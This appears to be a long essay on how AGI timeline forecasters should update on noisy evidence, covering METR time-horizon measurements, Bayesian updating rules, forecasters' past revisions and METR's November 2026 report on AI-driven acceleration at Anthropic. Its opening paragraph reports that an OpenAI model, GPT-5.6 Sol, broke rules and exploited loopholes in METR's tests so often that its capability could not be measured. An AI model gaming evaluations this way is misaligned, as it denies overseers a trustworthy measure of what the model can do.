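GPT-5.6 Sol's range comes from a different problem, which is how to score cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this OpenAI model broke rules or exploited loopholes in METR's tests more than any public model METR had evaluated. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but that removed some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals a year and a half of progress at the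 faster doubling time.

Mythos Preview's interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 months of progress. An error that size in one model's capability hardly matters to the date of AGI, but forecasters mostly want to know the pace of progress, which they estimate by comparing readings. If two models come out six months apart and each reading has that error, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.9 months. The measured pace could then easily be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.65 times the true one, and a forecaster using it could estimate a true five-year wait as anything from 3 to 14 years. With readings two years apart, the same errors distort the pace by only about 16%.

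Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 illustrates this with a real prior. Her median was a 24-hour horizon, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. If the horizon had grown steadily from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to her median, it would have reached about 7 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours.

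Measured in doublings, her year-end forecast had a standard deviation of 0.84 and the reading had one of about 0.93. If she was as unsure about February as about December, her gain should have been 0.45 and her best estimate for Opus 4.6 about 9 hours. If she was half as unsure about February, her gain should have been 0.17 and her estimate about 7.5 hours. Treating the surprise as a one-off jump would have raised her December median from 24 hours to between 26 and 31.

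Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but she felt that her forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative. One noisy reading could justify such a large revision only if it also changed her view of the pace of progress. Her reaction was borne out by the work week that Faisal mentions, which is about 40 hours, her 80th percentile, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

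Some errors affect every model in a test, so averaging several models' scores will not remove them. The LessWrong post *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* argued that forecasters had updated too much on METR's reading for Opus 4.5, and re-estimated it at 190 to 210 minutes. It also predicted that Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 would score high because of the mix of tasks in METR's test, not because the models were a leap forward. GPT-5.2 did score about six hours, which fits that explanation, but a real leap would have produced the same score, so the result does little to show which explanation is right.

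METR's change of tasks in January 2026 was a better check on its intervals. When it re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, the results generally fell within the earlier intervals, so those intervals were about wide enough to cover the change, at least for models whose time horizons were short enough to measure well.

For the newest models, the 80% horizon may be a more reliable guide because it is shorter, and METR has more short tasks. Naam estimates that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 4 hours. Benjamin Todd had said in advance that six hours would be a sign of acceleration, so the model fell short of his threshold. The gap is about two months of progress at the faster doubling time.

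### When one figure should give way

The gain formula moves the estimate by the same fraction of the gap, however large the gap is. With a gain of 0.5, a reading sixteen times higher than expected would multiply the estimate by four. This makes sense only if very large errors are as rare as a bell curve implies. In practice, an extremely improbable reading often means something has gone wrong with the test.

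A forecaster can allow for this by assigning some probability to the reading being faulty. The forecaster in the table expects a model's time horizon to be 20 hours. Her uncertainty and the normal measurement error each have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, which is about the measurement error for Mythos Preview. She also assigns a 5% chance to the reading being faulty, in which case its error has a standard deviation of four doublings.

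| Reading | Estimate from the plain formula | Chance that the reading is faulty | Estimate allowing for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 28 hours | 2% | 28 hours |
| 80 hours | 40 hours | 8% | 38 hours |
| 160 hours | 57 hours | 49% | 35 hours |
| 320 hours | 80 hours | 97% | 23 hours |

A higher reading raises her estimate up to a point. Beyond that, each further doubling of the reading makes it more likely to be faulty, which lowers her estimate until it is almost back to her starting figure.

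If she instead trusts the test but gives a 5% chance that her own view is badly wrong, a reading of 320 hours moves her estimate to about 280. If she gives a 5% chance to each kind of error, her forecast has two peaks of about equal size, near 20 and 320 hours, and their average would describe neither.

A distribution has heavy tails if it gives far more probability to extreme values than a bell curve does. When two sources of information conflict badly, the one with the heavier tails has less influence on the combined estimate. The idea goes back to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, and Philip Dawid (1973) and Anthony O'Hagan (1979) were among those who formalized it. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) describes an outlier as a source of information that conflicts with the others.

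*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) compares how priors with different tails behave when they conflict with the data. If the prior and the data both have normal distributions, the result is a compromise that is consistent with neither. If the prior instead has a Student distribution, the usual heavy-tailed substitute, the result follows the data but keeps a trace of the prior. Even heavier tails remove that trace completely.

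Those tails fail when the prior is extremely narrow, as an overconfident forecaster's would be. For that case Gagnon needed a distribution whose tails never decline. He assumes throughout that the data are trustworthy, so in his examples the data always override the prior. A forecaster can't make that assumption about AI benchmark results.

A forecaster can often judge whether her trend line or a measurement is more prone to large errors by looking at how the measurement was produced. GPT-5.6 Sol's 270-hour result includes attempts that METR knew were cheating, so she should trust her trend line over it. If a test is sound and several independent measurements agree, her trend line is more likely to be wrong. She should also make this judgment before seeing the result.

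### How evidence can widen a range

If a forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve, a new reading always narrows the range, and by the same amount whether or not it is surprising. Real forecasts often combine quite different stories about the future, in which case new evidence can leave the forecaster less sure than before.

Imagine that AGI arrives in about 3 years in a fast scenario and about 15 in a slow one, with a standard deviation of 2 years within each. If the fast scenario has probability *p*, the overall variance is:

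variance = 2² + *p*(1 − *p*) × 12²

The second term comes from not knowing which scenario is right, and it is largest when *p* is 50%. If a result raises the probability of the fast scenario from 10% to 50%, the average wait falls from 13.8 years to 9, but the standard deviation rises from 4.1 years to 6.3. The range widens because the forecaster has learned that she can no longer dismiss the fast scenario. If more evidence of the same kind raised the probability to 90%, the standard deviation would fall back to 4.1 years.

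Evidence should still reduce uncertainty on average. A result that is 90% likely in the fast scenario and 10% likely in the slow one would produce this rise from 10% to 50%. The result has an 18% chance of appearing overall, and if it doesn't appear, the probability of the fast scenario drops to about 1%. The variance rises from 17 to 40 if the result appears and falls to 5.7 if it doesn't, which gives a probability-weighted average of 11.9. A forecaster may therefore be right to become less certain after a particular test, but it is a mistake to expect a test to leave her less certain on average.

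Around the start of 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should shrink the uncertainty about when AI could take over coding. The project replied that the uncertainty should shrink in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but that it "could easily go up". The forecasters would probably be at least slightly more confident if timelines became shorter or stayed about the same, but they might be less confident if timelines became longer, because the probability would spread over more years in the late tail. Compute and the number of human researchers also grow more slowly later on, so each remaining step takes longer and the same uncertainty about the steps covers more years.

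Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2032 to January 2030, and his 80% interval shrank from about 58 years to 43, as this answer would lead us to expect. But the interval widened slightly on a logarithmic scale, because its latest date went from about 40 times as far away as its earliest to more than 50 times as far.

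## Whether forecasters move too much or too little

AGI forecasters have moved their dates by years, and some have moved them later and then earlier again within twelve months. Probability theory gives a fairer standard for judging these revisions than their direction does, since a critic can fault almost any record by calling later dates broken promises or earlier dates slow learning. However, we can learn less from it about a single forecaster than most critics would like.

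### Why revisions should average zero

A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. In the earlier example, a test score with a 28% chance of appearing would raise the probability of AGI by the end of 2028 from 20% to 43%, and its absence would lower it to 11%. The weighted average, 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, is about 20%. If it were 30%, she would already have a reason to say 30% today.

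The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a closely related principle in *Belief and the Will* (1984), that someone who knows what probability she will later hold should adopt it now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized the averaging rule in 2007 as "conservation of expected evidence". Mathematicians call a sequence that follows this rule a martingale.

A forecaster can predict the direction of her next revision without breaking the rule, as long as the possible moves, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, corrects the common belief that the rule forbids this. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, has a 99% chance of moving up one point and a 1% chance of moving down 99 points, which average to zero. The AGI forecaster above has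 a 72% chance of lowering her probability. She could make several small downward revisions in a row without making a mistake, provided she had allowed for a large upward one.

The rule also implies, as Carlsmith notes, that a probability has at most a 1/*x* chance of ever growing *x*-fold. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 should therefore think it at most 25% likely that her estimate will ever reach 20%.

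Carlsmith broke the rule himself when he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These estimates imply that he would give catastrophe only about an 8% chance if such systems existed. When he imagined facing one, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant, so he concluded that his 5% was too low. Timelines can contain the same inconsistency. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 60% likely that she will see a model run a research project alone next year, and that she would then give AGI by 2030 a 50% chance. She should already give it at least a 30% chance.

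### How waiting moves a median

A median date can recede for years without any error. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The probability that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.95^*n*, which reaches one half when:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5 years

At the start of 2026 the forecaster's median is mid-2039. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2031, she still gives it a 5% chance of arriving each year, so her median is then mid-2044. In 2026 she would have given this five-year shift a 77% chance.

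Her probabilities still follow the averaging rule. She began with a 51% chance of arrival by the end of 2039. By 2031 that has either dropped to 37% or, if AGI has arrived, risen to 100%, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 51%. The mean date follows the same rule, but the median does not have to. The average of the medians she might hold a year from now is about four months later than her present median.

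How fast the median arrival date moves later depends on the shape of the distribution. If arrival is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, an uneventful year moves the median by only six months. It moves much further if the forecaster is unsure of the yearly chance of arrival. If she thinks that chance is equally likely to be 20% or 2%, her median is about 8 years away. Five uneventful years would make the 2% figure much more probable and move her median date 16 years later.

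The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039. If 2039 passed without AGI and the experts learned nothing else, their median would move to about 2057. Anyone checking a forecaster's record should therefore compare the time remaining as well as the date.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Someone who keeps learning should, on average, become more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test that does not require knowing what the evidence was or how strong it was. For an event with probability *p*, they define uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a coherent forecaster:

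expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

If the probability moves from *p* to *q*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). The expected value of *q* is *p* under the averaging rule, so the expected difference is zero.

Their example is a bet that two coins will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, with uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

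Ryan Greenblatt's probability for the end of 2028 was 25% at the start of 2025, 15% that August and just under 30% the following April. Counting the last figure as 30%, movement is 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0325. His uncertainty rose by 0.0225, from 0.1875 to 0.21, whereas under the rule we would expect it to fall. Part of the rise comes from the slightly easier milestone he used in April. If we instead use his 26% for full automation, movement is 0.0221 and uncertainty rises by only 0.0049.

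Neither version shows that he overreacted, because movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average, and outsiders see only the case that happened. Suppose that in August he saw a one-in-three chance of evidence that would raise his forecast to 30% and a two-in-three chance of evidence that would lower it to 7.5%. The weighted average is 15%, so he was coherent. His uncertainty rises by 0.083 in the first case and falls by 0.058 in the second. Weighted by their chances, these changes give an expected reduction of 0.011, which equals the expected movement.

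An extreme path could still be evidence that a forecaster moves too much. Someone who starts at 25% should expect total movement of 0.1875 by the time the question is settled. Movement is never negative, so the chance that it exceeds twenty times this amount, or 3.75, is at most 5%. Greenblatt would have to make about 165 more swings of 15 points to reach 3.75. Augenblick and Rabin derive tighter limits, but they also show that no single path can prove a forecaster moves too little.

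The test works better on many forecasts at once. Researchers applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. In the sports markets of the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were about equal after the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

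AGI forecasters mostly publish dates, and the test does not transfer directly to dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent person could produce any sequence of expected values if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Readers can judge the movement only if they know the variance, because the expected sum of squared changes in the mean equals the expected fall in variance. A forecaster with a standard deviation of ten years has a variance of 100, which is equivalent to four moves of five years each before AGI arrives. Readers cannot make this comparison when a forecaster publishes a median without a range.

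### Weak and strong signals

Experiments can show errors that records of forecasts cannot, because the experimenter knows how far each person should have moved. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a question with two equally likely answers and a signal pointing to one of them. The signal had a known probability of being right, which the researchers set at 16 different values. If it was right 70% of the time, the correct response was to move from 50% to 70%.

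People moved too little when the signal was right at least two thirds of the time, and too far when it was right less than 60% of the time. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The estimated switch from overreaction to underreaction came at 64% accuracy, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which reproduces that switching point, the fitted curve is:

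perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

According to this curve, people would treat a result with a likelihood ratio of 10 as if the ratio were about 5, and one with a ratio of 1.1 as if it were nearly 1.2. Greenblatt's two revisions implied ratios of about 2, close to the point where people would neither overreact nor underreact.

The same researchers looked for the pattern where people had money at stake. They used more than 5 million bets on over 20,000 sporting events, and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 index. A day's news usually reveals little about the index three months ahead and much more about the index tomorrow. Option prices moved too much when expiry was months away, and too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks. The sports bets showed the same broad pattern.

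The question of when AGI will arrive is years from resolution, and most AI news is weak evidence about the date, so these results suggest that forecasters will overreact to the typical model release. But Augenblick and colleagues also found that people respond too little to the number of signals they receive. A forecaster could overreact to each release and still underreact to the combined evidence from twenty. The comparison is limited because the participants knew how accurate each signal was, while forecasters have to guess, and because participants with more practice in the experiment made smaller errors.

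### Two forecasters' medians since 2018

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have unusually long public records. The AI Futures Project compiled their median dates for AGI:

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
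| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026 the group moved its medians about a year and a half earlier, and in August Lifland and colleagues said their timelines had shortened slightly again.

The early entries are rough. Lifland inferred the 2070 and 2050 dates from the probabilities Kokotajlo had given on the forecasting site Metaculus for human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which may not happen at the same time as AGI. The twenty-year move within 2020 is therefore the gap between Lifland's guess at Kokotajlo's date for human-level AI and the date Kokotajlo stated for a different event.

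Kokotajlo's later moves changed his median date much more than the time remaining until it. His median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026. A forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, with a median four and a half years away, would have made nearly the same revision simply because AGI had not yet arrived. Under that assumption, the chance that it would not arrive by January 2026 was a little over 60%. Kokotajlo also gave other reasons, including an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, so elapsed time is not the whole explanation. But his move from 2027 to 2030 is weak evidence that 2027 had been a poor forecast.

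Lifland's record before 2025 looks more like slow revision. He moved his forecast earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031, even though the passage of time alone would have moved it later. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He moved his median ten years earlier then and another twelve by January 2024, probably because of GPT-4 and other progress that was faster than he expected. If he could have foreseen that he would keep moving earlier by this much, he should have moved further in 2022. But GPT-4 was new information, and he moved later twice in 2025, which he would not have done if he were merely catching up with the truth.

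Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. This convergence favours Kokotajlo only if AGI does come early. If it arrives in 2060, Lifland's first median will have been the most accurate in the table.

### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Opinion in the wider field changed direction twice in little more than a year. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said the first change came around the start of 2025, when OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, persuaded many people that AGI was close (80,000 Hours, 2026).

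By the second half of 2025 many of these people had moved their dates later. They had hoped training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make AI good at messier work such as organizing an event, and it mostly hadn't. Analysts also concluded that more than two thirds of the reasoning models' gains came from running them longer on each problem. Companies could not repeat that increase in running time without many more chips.

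The second turn came as Wiblin was finishing that episode. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" and said they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) attributes the turn mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He saw no progress on the obstacles that pessimists had emphasized, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job. The new evidence he lists for the year also includes signs that longer thinking time had mattered less than people believed, which undercuts one reason for the pessimism of 2025.

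Measured progress was much steadier than opinion. Wiblin reports that AI began advancing two to three times faster on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2024 and kept that pace into mid-2026. GPT-5 was on that trend, although the public took it as a flop. A steady trend can still justify some revision, since each month it continues makes an early end to it less likely. It is harder to see how a steady trend could justify moving a forecast later and then earlier again.

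Metaculus forecasts moved less than the commentary did. Before 2025, the median date for a demanding version of AGI had moved decades earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, it was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later. Metaculus listed October 2032 in late July 2026. The forecast wait was therefore 6.5 years, then almost 8, then 6.2. Up to a year of the 28-month delay in 2025 could have come simply from a year passing without AGI. From the start of 2025 to late July 2026, the forecast wait shortened by only about four months.

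Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, swung further. At the start of 2025 he said AGI was probably three to five years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces what he said later:

| When stated | Hassabis's estimate | Approximate dates |
|---|---|---|
| start of 2025 | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 |
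| October 2026 | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |

In October he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His dates have moved nearer in the ten months since December 2025, but they are almost the same as those he gave at the start of 2025. He attached no probabilities to these ranges, so they may express different degrees of confidence. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. A change in a company head's public statements is therefore a poor measure of how far his beliefs moved.

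### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI's date, but many shorter-term forecasts can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have been reasonable to assume that anything they said would take six months would take six to 18.

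| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
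| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| An unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, not yet verified |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most, so most other forecasters missed by more. The researchers' median answer was 2054, in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand people. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

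He made his formal forecasts after joining the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025. Three of the five outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and his forecasts for the other two were much too low. If these were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five about a quarter of the time, even if the questions were independent. His scoring is therefore better evidence about the direction of the errors than about anyone's calibration.

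The Forecasting Research Institute has found the same ranking of groups. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and related questions. Its later assessment, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. The Institute also reported that both groups on its present panel raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

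Forecasters have done better in other cases. In Epoch AI's survey on benchmarks for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The survey's forecast was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. It was badly wrong only for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, their forecasts were neither too early nor too late overall.

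Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

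The direction of forecasters' errors also depends on the kind of question. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Raising every forecast on the assumption that people underestimate AI would have made the overestimates worse.

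### Slow revision or one shared surprise

A long list of forecasts that were all too low looks like proof that forecasters revise too slowly. It could also come from a single mistake. The same few models set the records on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, and their usefulness also drives revenue. If those models improve faster than expected, every forecast is too low at once. When *n* errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

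*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten misses with a correlation of 0.8 amount to about 1.2 independent misses.

Todd's explanation of his early errors fits this. At the start of 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or the older one would return, so he often forecast something in between. That was reasonable if the two were about equally likely, but it guaranteed that those forecasts would all miss in the same direction. For example, if the old doubling time is seven months and the new one is four, 18 months allow 2.6 or 4.5 doublings, and the midpoint is 3.5. Every forecast at the midpoint will be too low by a factor of about two if the fast trend continues, or too high by the same factor if the slow trend returns.

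He also made an error of method by treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%. On a steadily growing measure, it is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This error would bias his forecasts for any benchmark that started near zero, whichever trend held. Todd says he corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

If forecasters revise too slowly, their forecasts will still be too low after a surprise is public, which a single shared surprise would not explain. There is some evidence of this. Todd's FrontierMath forecast of August 2025 was too low, although Epoch's faster trend had by then been running for almost a year. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of January 2026 was also too low, even though she had raised it to allow for the recent pace. Forecasters underestimated progress in 2022, when language models surprised Lifland and others, and again in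 2025 and 2026. These repeated underestimates are stronger evidence of slow revision than a dozen misses within one of those periods would be.

But people are more likely to write about a forecast that proved too conservative than about one that proved right. And in 2025 several well-informed forecasters, including Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, made the opposite mistake and had to move their dates later. The evidence supports a modest correction. A forecaster whose benchmark forecasts have repeatedly been too low should raise her next ones now, since she can correct for an error she can predict.

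### From benchmark scores to dates

It is less clear whether she should also bring forward her date for AGI. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks the prediction that AI would improve very fast has clearly come true, but the prediction that it would transform the world has not. He finds the lack of disruption more puzzling because the first prediction was right. Similarly, Todd underestimated progress in mathematics and programming but was correct that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

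Even the best-known benchmark trend may overstate AI's abilities. Wiblin points out that METR times people who are new to the software they work on. An employee who knew it well might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. Measured against that employee, a model's time horizon would be a tenth as long. The trend would be just as steep, but if horizons double every four months, AI would reach any given horizon about 13 months later.

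A forecaster who already thinks test scores carry over poorly to real work has little reason to change her date when scores are unexpectedly high. In her view, such scores are almost as likely if AGI is thirty years away as if it is five years away, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The revenue figures are harder for her to explain, because companies pay for AI that does work they value. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated revenue too.

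## METR's November 2026 report and the forecasts it moved

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of the company's own use of AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by years, and other forecasters also shortened theirs. The AI Futures Project had published its previous forecasts in August, so readers can estimate how strong the new evidence had to be to justify the changes.

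### What METR found

METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on each stage of training, and Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was helping. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Before METR published its report of about 100 pages, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The main estimate compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It covers only well-specified tasks, with clear criteria for success. Most of the METR staff on the project thought the pace had about doubled, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

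The supporting benchmark figure, 1.9 times the earlier pace, includes three new models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already reported a figure of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's was higher because it included the newer models.

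AI companies have usually made faster progress by using more compute, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this speed-up. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Luisa Rodriguez gives some of the reasoning in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. She says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

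Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

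METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. But it was not confident of this conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more details. Its estimate of the pace could also be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, or too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 had been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were a quarter higher, for example, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

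### What Anthropic had already said

Readers of Anthropic's own documents had seen similar figures before METR published.

| 2026 | Occasion | Anthropic's pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on the breakpoint |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | roughly constant |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| before METR's report | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
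| November | METR's report | 1.9 times |

In April, a single strong model could have explained the faster pace, but by November that pace had lasted another six months. Anyone who had already shortened a timeline because of the Haiku 5.5 figure should have shortened it only a little more because of the 1.9 figure. The main new information was that outsiders with access to internal data believed the 1.9 figure, attributed most of it to AI and saw no obstacle ahead.

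Anthropic has set a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and in September it still found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI.

METR's central estimates do not flatly contradict this. If the overall pace has doubled and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, just short of Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. But METR's range extends well past that threshold, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it.

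METR was more critical of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

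Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood in relation to that policy.

### From a faster pace to a date in 2027

The AI Futures Project's revision starts by separating AI's contribution from the rest. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. An overall pace of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72. The result depends heavily on both inputs:

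| Overall pace | AI's factor if it causes half the increase | AI's factor if it causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's range runs from a speedup that matches his forecast to one that at least doubles the pace.

To speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, employees must become much more than 1.7 times as productive, because compute also limits research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

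They converted the pace into a date by extrapolating research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from them. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) needs better research taste than the best human researchers. The simplest version of the extrapolation assumes that the recent rate of progress continues without speeding up again. They then compared the results with those from several other methods.

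| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste improves at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of AI's help keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| AI's help grows faster with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
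| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The agreement among the six methods provides less support than it normally would, because most of the inputs come from Anthropic and two of the methods use staff estimates of the kind METR considered very weak. Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion in AI progress, which is part of what a sceptic would dispute.

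The full model gives the earliest date because the forecasters ran it with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI had multiplied the pace by 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, AI usually already has the research taste of a median human researcher, and each improvement speeds up the next. When the forecasters also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

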